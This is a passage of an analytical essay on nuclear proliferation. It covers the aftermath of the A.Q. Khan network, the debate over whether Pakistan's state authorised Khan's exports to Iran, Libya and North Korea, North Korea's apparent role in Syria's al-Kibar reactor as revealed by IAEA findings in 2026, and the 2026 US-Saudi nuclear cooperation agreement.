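Officials kept the seizure quiet at first. The seizure gave them physical proof they could show Libya and Pakistan without revealing their informants. Libya, already negotiating with Washington and London, announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programme. Early in 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that the United States would soon make its evidence public. Pakistan detained Khan, who confessed on television on 4 February and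 received a pardon.

Libya gave inspectors wide access, but its first account left out all its dealings with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them only in 2007, from members of the network. Pakistan answered written questions and sent centrifuge parts for testing, but did not let any foreign investigator interview Khan.

The criminal cases were slow and the punishments fairly light. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing any charges and decided in 2008 to release him. In South Africa, Johan Meyer admitted knowing that the equipment his company had made for Libya was for an enrichment plant. His testimony led to further arrests. The three Tinners accepted a plea bargain in 2012. Urs and Marco received sentences of 50 and 41 months, which they had already served in detention, and their father received a suspended sentence, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner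 files*. As of 2006, Pakistan had not prosecuted anyone.

### Waiting or acting sooner

The argument for waiting is that an early arrest would have removed one member of the network and warned the others. By watching until 2003, the Americans and British learned who the main members were, what Libya had ordered and when a shipment would leave Dubai. They also gathered enough evidence to make denial difficult. Pakistan had rejected earlier accusations against Khan, and Washington had been unwilling or unable to show it convincing proof. Since only Pakistan could arrest Khan, acting on weaker evidence might have achieved very little.

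Albright and Hinderstein report that publicity about the BBC China seizure apparently alerted some members of the Khan network, who destroyed evidence before investigators reached them.

The harm from waiting depended on what the network delivered in the meantime. Most of what Libya received after 2000 was hardware that it could not yet use and later gave up. But it also received the weapon design during those years, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. Public sources do not show whether American intelligence knew about the design when the network delivered it.

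Waiting to stop the network looks much worse in Iran's case. Iran received the centrifuges and the better drawings between 1994 and 1996, after Western agencies had begun to suspect Pakistani help, and it kept them. Albright and Hinderstein argue that Washington too often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan, and the delay was hardly a deliberate decision to watch and learn. Waiting was probably justified between 2000 and 2003, when agencies had informants and a plan to use what they learned, but it is much harder to defend in the decade before that.

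### The electronic files

The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Some of the members' weapon documents were more up to date than the casting instructions found in Iran. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* describes a report that an advanced design, more compact and more powerful than the one in Libya, had turned up on computers in Switzerland, in Bangkok and in several other cities. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

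Swiss investigators had seized the Tinners' files without at first realising what was in them. IAEA experts identified weapon plans among the papers in 2006, and that July the American attorney general alerted the Swiss justice minister. The United States suggested handing the plans to a state entitled to have nuclear weapons, on terms that would still let Swiss prosecutors use them.

The Swiss cabinet never considered that proposal, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by a parliamentary oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales. In November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of all the evidence seized from the family, not just the weapon plans. The IAEA supervised the destruction. According to Swissinfo, the government said that the plans might fall into the hands of terrorists or an unauthorised state, and that the Nonproliferation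 Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them.

One diplomatic source did not believe this, telling Crail that if the Swiss could protect billions in numbered bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs". He suspected the government wanted to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. The oversight body called the destruction disproportionate and noted that the cabinet had taken sixteen months to consider the security risk seriously, but it did not endorse his theory.

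Then, on 16 December 2008, a prosecutor found 39 binders of copies in his office's archive. The police had offered the office a duplicate set in 2006, someone had accepted it without telling the prosecutor in charge, and everyone had forgotten it. More copies had reached the federal courts during the legal proceedings. *Rapport annuel 2009* (Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales, 2010), by the same parliamentary committees, describes what followed.

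The binders contained 103 pages of weapon plans, or 58 without duplicates. In June 2009 the cabinet decided to destroy these as well. The investigating magistrate wanted them as evidence and had police search the federal police headquarters. They seized a safe that he thought held the keys to the files, but they did not get the files.

The Swiss government asked the IAEA to take the weapon plans, but the agency refused. It advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not normally hold such documents, although a criminal case could justify keeping them temporarily under strict control. It added that destroying them was the surest way to prevent access. No treaty barred Switzerland from holding the enrichment papers, and Swiss law allowed any private citizen to own similar ones. At the time, the government was restricting the magistrate's access to the evidence in his own case.

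The cabinet eventually agreed to wait until the Tinners' case was over. After the judgments became final in February 2013, officials destroyed the copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment papers that the agency asked to keep.

The Swiss government wanted to get rid of every copy, had legal authority over the offices that held them, and set up a special group to collect them. It still missed 39 binders in a locked government archive. Investigators elsewhere were dealing with people in several countries who had strong reasons to lie, and some of those people had time to hide their files. An inspector can compare a centrifuge order with the machines in a warehouse to see how many are missing, but investigators looking for copied files had no known total to check their finds against.

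### Could it happen again?

In 2005, experts told the Council on Foreign Relations that Khan's capture would slow the nuclear black market, but probably not for long. Albright and Hinderstein warned the same year that the copied centrifuge files could become the core of a new network.

Nobody has yet found another network on the scale of Khan's. Writing in 2023, Salisbury knew of none quite like it in the previous twenty years. He thought the danger had subsided but not disappeared, and that North Korea was the most likely successor because it has the technology and its own procurement networks, and it needs money. North Korean nuclear sales would probably need approval from the top of the government.

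Governments also closed some of the gaps the network had used. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw proliferation to non-state actors and to control its exports. The next month the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should be able to block exports of an unlisted item they suspect is for a weapons programme. But such laws work only where officials enforce them. South Africa and Turkey already belonged to the suppliers' group when workshops there were making parts for Libya.

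A full-service network may also have fewer customers now. Iran and North Korea learned to buy what they needed piece by piece, as Pakistan had done in the 1970s, and more information about centrifuges is now public. A government with capable engineers has less reason to pay a middleman's prices, and other governments would face the same problems Libya did.

Khan's whole operation therefore seems unlikely to be repeated, because it depended on one man's control of a national laboratory and on a large stock of unwanted machines. A smaller trade in designs and advice is more plausible and harder to detect. Albright points out that the Additional Protocol's rules on what states must report to inspectors still give too little attention to technical data and training. The Tinners gave Libya this kind of help, and the authorities saw almost none of it for years, until Libya decided to give up its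 programme.

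## Pakistan, North Korea and the question of who authorised the exports

Unlike Khan's other sales, his dealings with North Korea apparently did not involve his partners in Europe and Dubai. Pakistan's government was also already buying missiles from North Korea. State involvement is therefore easier to suspect in this case than in his sales to other customers.

### Missiles and centrifuges

In the early 1990s Pakistan could make a nuclear weapon but had few good ways to deliver one. India was developing ballistic missiles. American sanctions had held up F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had ordered, and most European suppliers had agreed not to export missile technology. China sold Pakistan short-range solid-fuel missiles, but Khan's rivals at the atomic energy commission handled those. Khan's laboratory was responsible for liquid-fuel missiles, and North Korea had a suitable one, the No-dong,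 with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres.

Pakistani officials went to see a missile prototype in 1992, and Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993. In November 1995 the two countries apparently agreed on 12 to 25 missiles and at least one launcher, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter in a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. Khan's laboratory tested its version of the missile, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Khan went to North Korea at least 13 times, by Laufer's count.

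The most detailed account of what North Korea received from Pakistan comes from Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in 1998 and seized power a year later. In his 2006 memoir he wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges of both Pakistani types, a flow meter and some special oils, and had coached North Koreans and let them visit secret plants. In 2005 he had put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen". In February 2004 he had said that Pakistan's investigation found no transfers except those to Iran and Libya, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006), a report for the US Congress.

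Two dozen centrifuges cannot make enough uranium for a bomb, but North Korea could copy them, and Khan reportedly also supplied a list of firms that sold parts. North Korea was soon trying to buy 200 tonnes of aluminium tubing, enough for up to 4,000 machines. Late in 2010 it showed visiting American experts an enrichment plant and told them the plant was running, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*.

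North Korea had good reason to want enrichment. It had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and a centrifuge plant is much harder to spot by satellite than a reactor.

### Did the centrifuges pay for the missiles?

Many analysts suspect a swap because Pakistan was nearly broke. In 1996 its foreign reserves stood at $773 million, about three weeks of imports, and it needed the International Monetary Fund's help to avoid default. Musharraf insisted that "whatever we bought from North Korea is with money", and Pakistan puts the price at $210 million.

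Pakistan could have afforded the $210 million. The IISS dossier notes that the country's arms imports in 1995–96 were worth $819 million, and that the price was in line with that of other North Korean missiles. Hwang Jang Yop, a defector from the North Korean leadership, said the two countries agreed in the summer of 1996 to exchange missiles for enrichment technology. If he had the date right, the agreement came after the missile order and may have covered something beyond it.

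In July 2011, *The Washington Post* published a letter to Khan dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's trade in missiles and nuclear technology. The letter asked Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a North Korean envoy, who would take them home on the plane that had brought missile parts. It also said that $3 million had gone to one Pakistani officer, and $500,000 and some jewellery to another.

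Khan had given the letter to the British journalist Simon Henderson. The officers it named called it a fake, according to DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*. Henderson replies in *For the Love of Money* (2011) that senior American officials and the IAEA's former chief investigator of Khan found the letter consistent with what they knew.

A specialist quoted anonymously in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought the letter genuine, even though Khan stood to gain from a document that incriminated generals. This was partly because Khan would have forged something that supported his own story better. The letter shows him running the trade himself. It also accuses the military's spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), of obstructing that trade and trying to kill his North Korean contact, whereas Khan had been claiming that the ISI was his partner. The specialist also suggests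 that Pakistan may have paid cash for the finished missiles but probably not for the missile factory that North Korea helped it set up.

That seems the best way to reconcile the evidence, though it relies heavily on one letter and doesn't establish who approved the exchange. The missile technology went to Khan's laboratory, which tested a missile a year before the atomic energy commission did. Khan therefore had his own reasons to trade spare centrifuges for it.

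### The case that Khan acted for himself

In a 2005 thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, Clary concludes that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". In passages quoted by Dawn, he argues that the dangers to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small for the state to have wanted the sales. The people who visibly gained were Khan and his associates, who had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland.

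The 1990 offer to Iraq supports Clary's argument. Iraq had just fought an eight-year war with Iran, which was already Khan's customer, and it is hard to imagine a foreign policy that called for arming both. The terms, $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on everything bought, were also those of a broker.

Khan's televised confession in February 2004 is weaker evidence than it appears that the government never authorised any of the exports. He was under arrest when he said this and was pardoned soon afterwards. In May 2008 he told *The Guardian* that he had not confessed of his own free will and that the text "was handed into my hand", according to Trend's *Khan retracts nuclear confession* (2008). In June he said he had only introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses, according to The Financial Express' *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants* (2008). A month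 later he claimed that the army had "complete knowledge" of a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, and that security officials had supervised the loading. Musharraf's spokesman called this "all lies", according to CBS News' *Khan*.

These stories concern different customers, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but in each of them Khan blames somebody else. During the 2003–04 investigation he also wrote private accounts that named senior officers, and sent the accounts abroad for safekeeping. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), points out that Khan would have had reason to accuse his partners if he expected them to betray him, and that he might equally have accused innocent men. Khan's statements are weak evidence either way about who authorised the exports.

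### The case for state policy

The evidence that the Pakistani state authorised the exports is strongest for North Korea, where the army was most closely involved. Military officers travelled there with Khan, and Pakistani air force planes, or charter planes connected to the air force, probably carried some of the centrifuges. The army had dominated nuclear policy since 1977 and would certainly have discussed buying the No-dong missile. The IISS dossier finds it unlikely that those running the missile trade knew nothing of the nuclear trade alongside it. But it adds that the missile trade gave Khan excellent cover, because crews were already moving secret military cargo that nobody inspected.

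The case that Pakistani officials authorised the exports to Iran largely concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, who wanted the two countries to join in "strategic defiance" of the United States. Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador, said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that Pakistan would help with the nuclear programme in return for oil and conventional weapons. A former Pakistani minister recalled Beg proposing such a sale to him too. Beg denies having authorised any transfer.

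According to Oakley, Pakistan's president and prime minister then told Iran they had not approved the deal and would not carry it out. Khan's deliveries to Iran expanded from 1994, after all three men had left office. The dossier found no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order to supply Iran.

Pakistan's behaviour after Khan's confession looks like concealment, but it has other possible explanations. A pardon avoided a trial at which Khan could have named generals. Only the military could question him, and in 2010 the government asked a court to stop him from speaking to foreign media. Even a government with nothing to hide about the exports would have wanted to keep foreigners away from a man who knew so much about its bomb, and prosecuting a national hero would have been unpopular. Pakistan also had no legal duty to hand him over. Shireen Mazari, who headed a government-funded institute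 in Islamabad, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* that neither Khan nor Pakistan had broken international law, since Pakistan never signed the Nonproliferation Treaty.

Musharraf's account, if true, is evidence against an official export policy. He wrote that he heard in early 1999 that North Korean nuclear experts, posing as missile engineers, were receiving secret briefings at Khan's laboratory. He questioned Khan, who denied it. In 2000 intelligence officers raided a plane bound for North Korea after a foreign agency warned of "irregular cargo", but somebody had tipped Khan off and they found nothing.

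If the government raided the cargo, it probably was not running the trade, unless it staged the raid for the agency that sent the warning. But even on this account, Musharraf left Khan in charge of the laboratory for about two years after the first report.

### Freelancing that the army tolerated

Pollack describes a third possibility between a state policy and a lone criminal, which he calls "the coalition of the corrupt". An ambitious scientist makes private deals with particular officers, who control access to the technology and take a share in return for ignoring the exports. Powerful people therefore know about the exports without any cabinet having decided on them.

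The North Korean letter, if genuine, fits this account best. The specialist writing in Arms Control Wonk argues that the money was a bribe, because a payment to the state would have gone to a bureaucrat in an office and would be unlikely to have included diamonds and rubies.

Tolerated freelancing also helps explain how the exports began. Tertrais (2007), in *Not a 'Wal-Mart', but an 'Imports-Exports Enterprise'*, argues that understanding what Khan later sold requires looking back to Pakistan's import network of the 1970s. Because the state had set up that network, officers who noticed a strange crate or an unexplained trip to Dubai had good reason to assume that Khan was buying for Pakistan and some reason not to ask about it.

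Who authorised the exports probably differed by customer, as the IISS dossier also concludes. In Iran's case, one powerful general favoured a deal, the civilian leaders refused it, and Khan went ahead under governments too divided to control him. In North Korea's case, senior Pakistani officers very probably knew about the exports, whether or not anyone formally approved them.

The exports to Libya look much more like private business. Khan made the largest deliveries from Dubai after losing his laboratory, and many of the parts never passed through Pakistan. After September 2001 Pakistan depended on American goodwill, and $100 million would have been a poor return for risking it. Libya's uranium hexafluoride fits this explanation less well. Tahir said it had travelled on Pakistani planes, and American analysts traced it to North Korea, partly from plutonium on a container. The IAEA's less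 extensive tests did not find the same traces. If the Americans were right, North Korea had gone from customer to supplier within a few years.

### Why the government could not see what Khan sold

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, Pakistan's government, relied on an agent, Khan, who knew far more than it did about what he was doing. A principal can inspect an agent's work or reward him for results. Pakistan rewarded Khan for enriched uranium, which he delivered, and largely gave up on inspection.

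Pakistan had understandable reasons for giving Khan so little oversight. He had to deceive foreign governments to buy anything, so he needed secret money, false customers and shipments that Pakistani customs officers did not inspect. General Zia, who ruled from 1977 to 1988, feared foreign spies and divided the programme so that few officials saw more than their own part of it. Only the president could question what Khan brought in or sent out. The laboratory's security staff reported to Khan, and their job was to protect him from outsiders.

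Under these conditions, a sale looks almost the same as a purchase because both involve the same middlemen, Dubai companies and unopened crates. The government could see that Khan's plant was producing uranium without knowing that he was ordering far more parts than the plant needed.

The Pakistani government had other sources of information but made little use of them. The atomic energy commission complained about A. Q. Khan repeatedly, and officials attributed the complaints to rivalry. In 1989 the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that the scientist was meeting suspicious characters in Dubai. The president warned the scientist to stay clear of the ISI. He may have been protecting the purchases that Pakistan still relied on rather than any sales. After Zia's death in 1988, the president, the prime minister and the army chief were competing for power, and none of them firmly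 controlled the programme.

Clary concludes that governments find it hard to weigh abstract safety against an urgent need for speed and flexibility. An audit would have immediately caused delay and risked leaks, while the damage from a side business was uncertain and years away.

The government's ignorance of the exports is a better explanation for the 1980s than for the end of the 1990s. By 1999 Musharraf had a specific report about North Koreans at the laboratory, but he had no safe way to punish Khan, who was popular and could expose state secrets and implicate officers. In the supplier's inequality, the expected punishment *qs* had been close to zero for Khan personally for more than a decade. A government may also choose not to investigate, because it can more easily deny exports it doesn't know about.

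### What depends on the answer

If Pakistan's leaders ordered the exports, other governments could hope to stop them with threats or inducements to those leaders. If Khan was acting for himself, stopping the exports required audits and tighter control of his laboratory, and pressure on the government would help only if it was able to impose those measures.

Whether Pakistan's government authorised the exports also mattered under American law. Proof that it had swapped centrifuges for missiles could have triggered sanctions against a country whose help Washington wanted against terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department told Congress in March 2003 that the facts did not warrant sanctions. Both governments therefore had reason to favour the account that a scientist had acted alone, so American acceptance of that account is weak evidence that it was true.

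Kroenig counts Pakistan's exports as one of four main historical cases. His definition covers only state-sponsored transfers, as the Wilson Center notes, so any purely private sales would have to be removed from his data.

The cases he would lose support only part of his theory. Pakistan could never have invaded Libya or North Korea, which fits what the theory expects of a supplier. The theory also expects the supplier and recipient to share an enemy, but neither country was an enemy of India. The shared enemy would have to be the United States, whose aid and weapons Pakistan wanted for most of this period. Beg did see the United States roughly that way, and Khan reportedly told interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan, but neither man's view was settled government policy. A more cautious count would include North Korea, where the army very probably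 knew, and exclude Libya. Whether to include Iran depends on how far an army chief's wishes count as the state's when the president and prime minister have refused.

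## North Korea and the reactor in Syria

North Korea has supplied nuclear assistance as well as buying it from Pakistan. On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. The building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, which North Korea very probably helped to build. While President Bashar al-Assad was in power, Syria denied that there had been a reactor. Since he fell in December 2024, a new government has let inspectors see what was left, which makes it possible to check much of what Israel and the United States claimed.

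### How Israel found the reactor

Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) gives the fullest account, though much of it comes from Israeli sources. General Mohammed Suleiman, a close aide to Assad, ran the project from an office outside the regular defence establishment. He did not trust Syrian electronic communications, so motorcycle couriers carried his orders in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said that staff sent to the site learned nothing beyond their own speciality.

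The secrecy worked for several years. Construction began in the early 2000s, but Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, put Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when, according to the journalist David Makovsky, Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was at an IAEA meeting. They copied files from his computer, including photographs taken inside the building. A book on the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, describes a similar theft from a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July. Both thefts may have happened, but the first mattered more because the head of the Mossad took its results to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

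Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush believed the evidence but preferred to expose the project and apply diplomatic pressure, which Olmert thought would not be enough. Israeli analysts estimated that the reactor would start up in about two months, and Israel attacked alone.

### Syria's denials and the 2011 finding

Several weeks later Assad told the BBC that the building was "related to the military", unfinished and empty, and that Syria was not interested in nuclear activity. Syria could have supported this story by inviting journalists to look. Instead it cleared away the ruins very quickly, as al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) points out.

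IAEA inspectors took samples at the site in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Othman said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency answered that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. Othman also denied that anyone had found graphite there, which this type of reactor contains in large amounts.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American research institute, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, relied partly on American intelligence, mainly aerial photographs, which he had tried to corroborate with public evidence. The next month the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Syria never fully answered the agency's questions while Assad was in power.

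### What the new government revealed

On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a storage site that the previous government had never declared. When the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited in August, his team had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had cited an American official who said to expect yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore that is much further from use in a reactor than fuel rods are. Inspectors also visited a place where Syria had stored large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

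*IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), a Reuters article, summarises a confidential IAEA report of 1 September. The IAEA concluded that the bombed building was a reactor under construction, that its fuel came from a plant in Syria, and that the old government should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. Excavation at al-Kibar had also uncovered part of the cooling system.

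The report connected three further locations to the reactor, including one meant for "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). This helps answer a question from 2008, when Israeli officials knew of no Syrian plant that could separate plutonium and wondered where Syria meant to do it. The IAEA does not report that Syria ever operated such a plant or separated any plutonium.

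Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". An inspector is right to be that cautious, but a secret reactor of this type, combined with plans for reprocessing, is hard to explain except as a way to build a bomb.

On 9 September the board voted unanimously to end the investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026). Excavation was continuing, and the agency was still waiting for some laboratory results.

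### The evidence against North Korea

The IAEA has established that the building was a nuclear reactor, but not who helped to build it. In 2011 it said it had received information suggesting North Korean assistance. In September 2026 Grossi told reporters that he had no instructions to investigate the connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

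The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the reactor as similar to the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium, and presents the similarity as part of what the IAEA confirmed. But news agencies that saw the confidential report describe the reactor only as gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, so the comparison may be the EU's own. Either way, a resemblance is better evidence of where the design came from than of who did the work.

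The evidence that North Koreans were personally involved comes mostly from intelligence services. American officials said in April 2008 that they had suspected nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria for years, and a diplomatic cable the next day claimed "strong evidence" that North Korea had helped with the reactor. Yadlin says pictures from inside the building showed several North Koreans. Israeli agents reportedly also found a photograph of Othman with a senior figure from North Korea's nuclear programme.

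In August 2026, a former director at the Syrian research centre told the television channel Al Sharq that North Korea had provided "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance". He said Syria had provided the site, the security and the infrastructure.

There was good reason to be sceptical in 2008, because Israel had just bombed the building and wanted to justify it, and American claims about Iraq's weapons had recently turned out to be false. Inspectors have since confirmed the parts of the intelligence about Syria that they could check, including the type of reactor, which makes the rest considerably more believable. The Syrian witness also had no obvious reason to support an Israeli story.

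The extent of North Korea's help is much less clear. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies proliferation, told Zappei and Colborne's agency, AFP, that the new findings do not fill in the missing information about North Korea's cooperation. In its statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), Britain asks for more information on where the uranium came from. Syria could have extracted some of it from its own phosphates, since the IAEA helped set up a pilot plant for this near Homs in the 1980s. But a pilot plant seems small for 73 tonnes, so a foreign supplier is a real possibility.

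Questions about North Korea's role in the reactor may never be answered. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, notes that the UN no longer has a panel to track North Korea's involvement. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024).

### Whether the reactor counts as sensitive assistance

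Kroenig's definition of sensitive nuclear assistance excludes reactors, so al-Kibar would not count even if North Korea designed the entire reactor.

The definition seems wrong for this reactor, although it is sensible for most. Al-Kibar was not civil nuclear cooperation either, because Syria declared nothing. The type of reactor also matters, because this one would have run on natural uranium, so Syria needed no enrichment plant to fuel it.

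The planned reprocessing site could change the classification. If North Korea was also going to help with reprocessing, the project as a whole would meet the definition, either from the start or once that work began. No public evidence shows that North Korea was going to help with it. A cautious researcher might therefore exclude the case from a statistical count but include it in a history of how states have tried to get plutonium.

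### The uranium that reached Libya

American analysts also traced Libya's uranium hexafluoride to North Korea, partly from plutonium traces on a container, but the IAEA did not confirm the traces. Tahir, the Khan network's middleman, said that the uranium had come on Pakistani planes. Both accounts could be true, because North Korean uranium could have passed through Pakistan. But the traces would be evidence only that the container had been in North Korea, and someone else could have filled it later. If the uranium was North Korean, the North Korean government might have thought that it was selling to Pakistan and not known about Libya.

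The Syrian findings strengthen the case that North Korea was willing to export nuclear technology, which makes the Libyan claim a little more plausible but does not confirm it. The claim about Syria rested on photographs and a building that inspectors could eventually dig up, and no comparable evidence about Libya is public. The uranium allegedly sold to Libya would still have needed enrichment, so that sale, too, would fall outside the strict definition of sensitive assistance.

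### Why North Korea helped

The simplest explanation for North Korea's help is money. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that Syria bought the reactor and that Iran financed it, although Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what it was paying for. An Israeli adviser claimed in 2008 that Iran was to receive some of the plutonium. The Bush administration did not endorse that claim, and nobody has established that the three countries had a joint agreement. If Iran did pay, more money was available for the deal than Syria had alone.

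Syria was also an old military client of North Korea. According to Khalid (2025), a columnist in *The Korea Times*, North Korea sent Syria advisers and air-defence systems in the 1960s for Syria's wars with Israel. The CIA told Congress that Syria's liquid-fuel missile programme depended on foreign help, particularly from North Korea. After an explosion destroyed a North Korean railway station in April 2004, journalists reported that about 12 Syrian technicians were among the dead and linked them to a military shipment.

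These ties explain how Syria could make such a request and why each side trusted the other to keep quiet. But they had existed for over 30 years before work on the reactor began, so they do not explain much by themselves.

The third explanation, that North Korea had little to lose, is only partly right. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006, several years after construction started, so UN sanctions cannot have made the original decision easier. North Korea also still risked whatever it then hoped to gain from its 1994 agreement with the United States. The argument is stronger after 2006, because a government already under sanctions has less to fear from more of them. American officials said that North Korean help to Syria continued after the strike. The arms trade also seems to have survived. According to JNS's *UN* (2017), UN experts reported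 that year that two states had recently intercepted North Korean shipments bound for Syria's chemical weapons programme.

Kroenig's theory fits this case reasonably well too. North Korea could never have sent an army to Syria, so a Syrian bomb would not have limited North Korea's freedom of action, and both governments regarded the United States as an enemy. But a Syrian bomb would mainly have threatened Israel, and it is hard to see what North Korea would have gained from that.

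Money therefore seems the best explanation, and the old ties explain why Syria was the customer. Syria had been buying North Korean weapons for decades, and a supplier that expects more orders has a commercial reason to deliver something that works. North Korea's help was good, since al-Kibar was almost ready to run, but good help is poor evidence of a strategic motive when the two sides do regular business.

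### What the strike removed

Yadlin says that Israel concentrated on the main building because any uranium Syria held would be of little use without a reactor. Later events have largely supported his view. There is no public evidence that Syria started another reactor, and the fuel stayed behind walls for almost 19 years. The fuel was still a risk, because a government with access to a suitable reactor could have used it to make plutonium.

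Syria also had little of the knowledge it needed to rebuild. Suleiman had told his staff so little about each other's work that probably few Syrians understood the whole project, and an Israeli sniper killed him in August 2008. By contrast, Israel had trained enough people by 1960 to continue its programme after France withdrew.

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar before it was finished. North Korea perhaps lost some future income, but it was not attacked, and it kept the design, the engineers and its own reactor at Yongbyon. It could have offered the same help to another customer. That customer would still have needed several years and a large building, which another government might have found and bombed during construction.

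## The 2026 nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia

The suppliers in the earlier cases mostly worked in secret, but in July 2026 the United States openly signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil, with weaker inspections than the United States usually demands. Kroenig's strategic theory predicts that a state able to fight almost anywhere will refuse to provide such help, so the agreement may be a counterexample, depending on what the United States has promised.

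### What the agreement permits

American companies cannot sell certain nuclear materials and technology to a country without a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States and Saudi Arabia had discussed one for more than a decade. Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and the Trump administration eventually dropped both demands, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July. His Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July, the day President Trump announced it.

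Most of the agreement covers ordinary civil nuclear cooperation. American companies may supply reactors, equipment and low-enriched uranium for 30 years, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. Saudi Arabia may not use any of this for military purposes, and it needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel or to pass anything on to a third country. The main project is a set of AP1000 power reactors worth tens of billions of dollars to the manufacturer, Westinghouse, according to Gardner's *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, only a research reactor that was built by an Argentine company and has no fuel in it.

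Once the agreement is in force, the two governments begin a two-year joint study of enrichment. They may then agree in writing to enrich uranium to at most 5 per cent, which is enough for most power reactors. Raising the limit to 20 per cent would require a second study. Any transfer of enrichment technology would also require further talks and approval under both countries' laws. The 5 per cent limit offers only limited reassurance, because enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

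Trump wrote, "There will be no enrichment of material!", which is hard to reconcile with the text he had approved. But Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, points out that the text does not oblige the United States to supply any sensitive technology. Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term. Menton finds it hard to imagine the study recommending enrichment, since buying fuel abroad is cheaper and Iran might attack an enrichment plant.

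She may be underestimating Saudi persistence. The two governments will conduct the study themselves, and Prince Abdulaziz said in 2023 that his country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", partly for export. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may go ahead after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner. The Nonproliferation Treaty already lets Saudi Arabia enrich under safeguards, so the clause would be a Saudi promise to wait ten years, even if it also looks like an American concession. Nobody outside the two governments and Congress can check the clause, because the details are probably in one of two confidential side letters.

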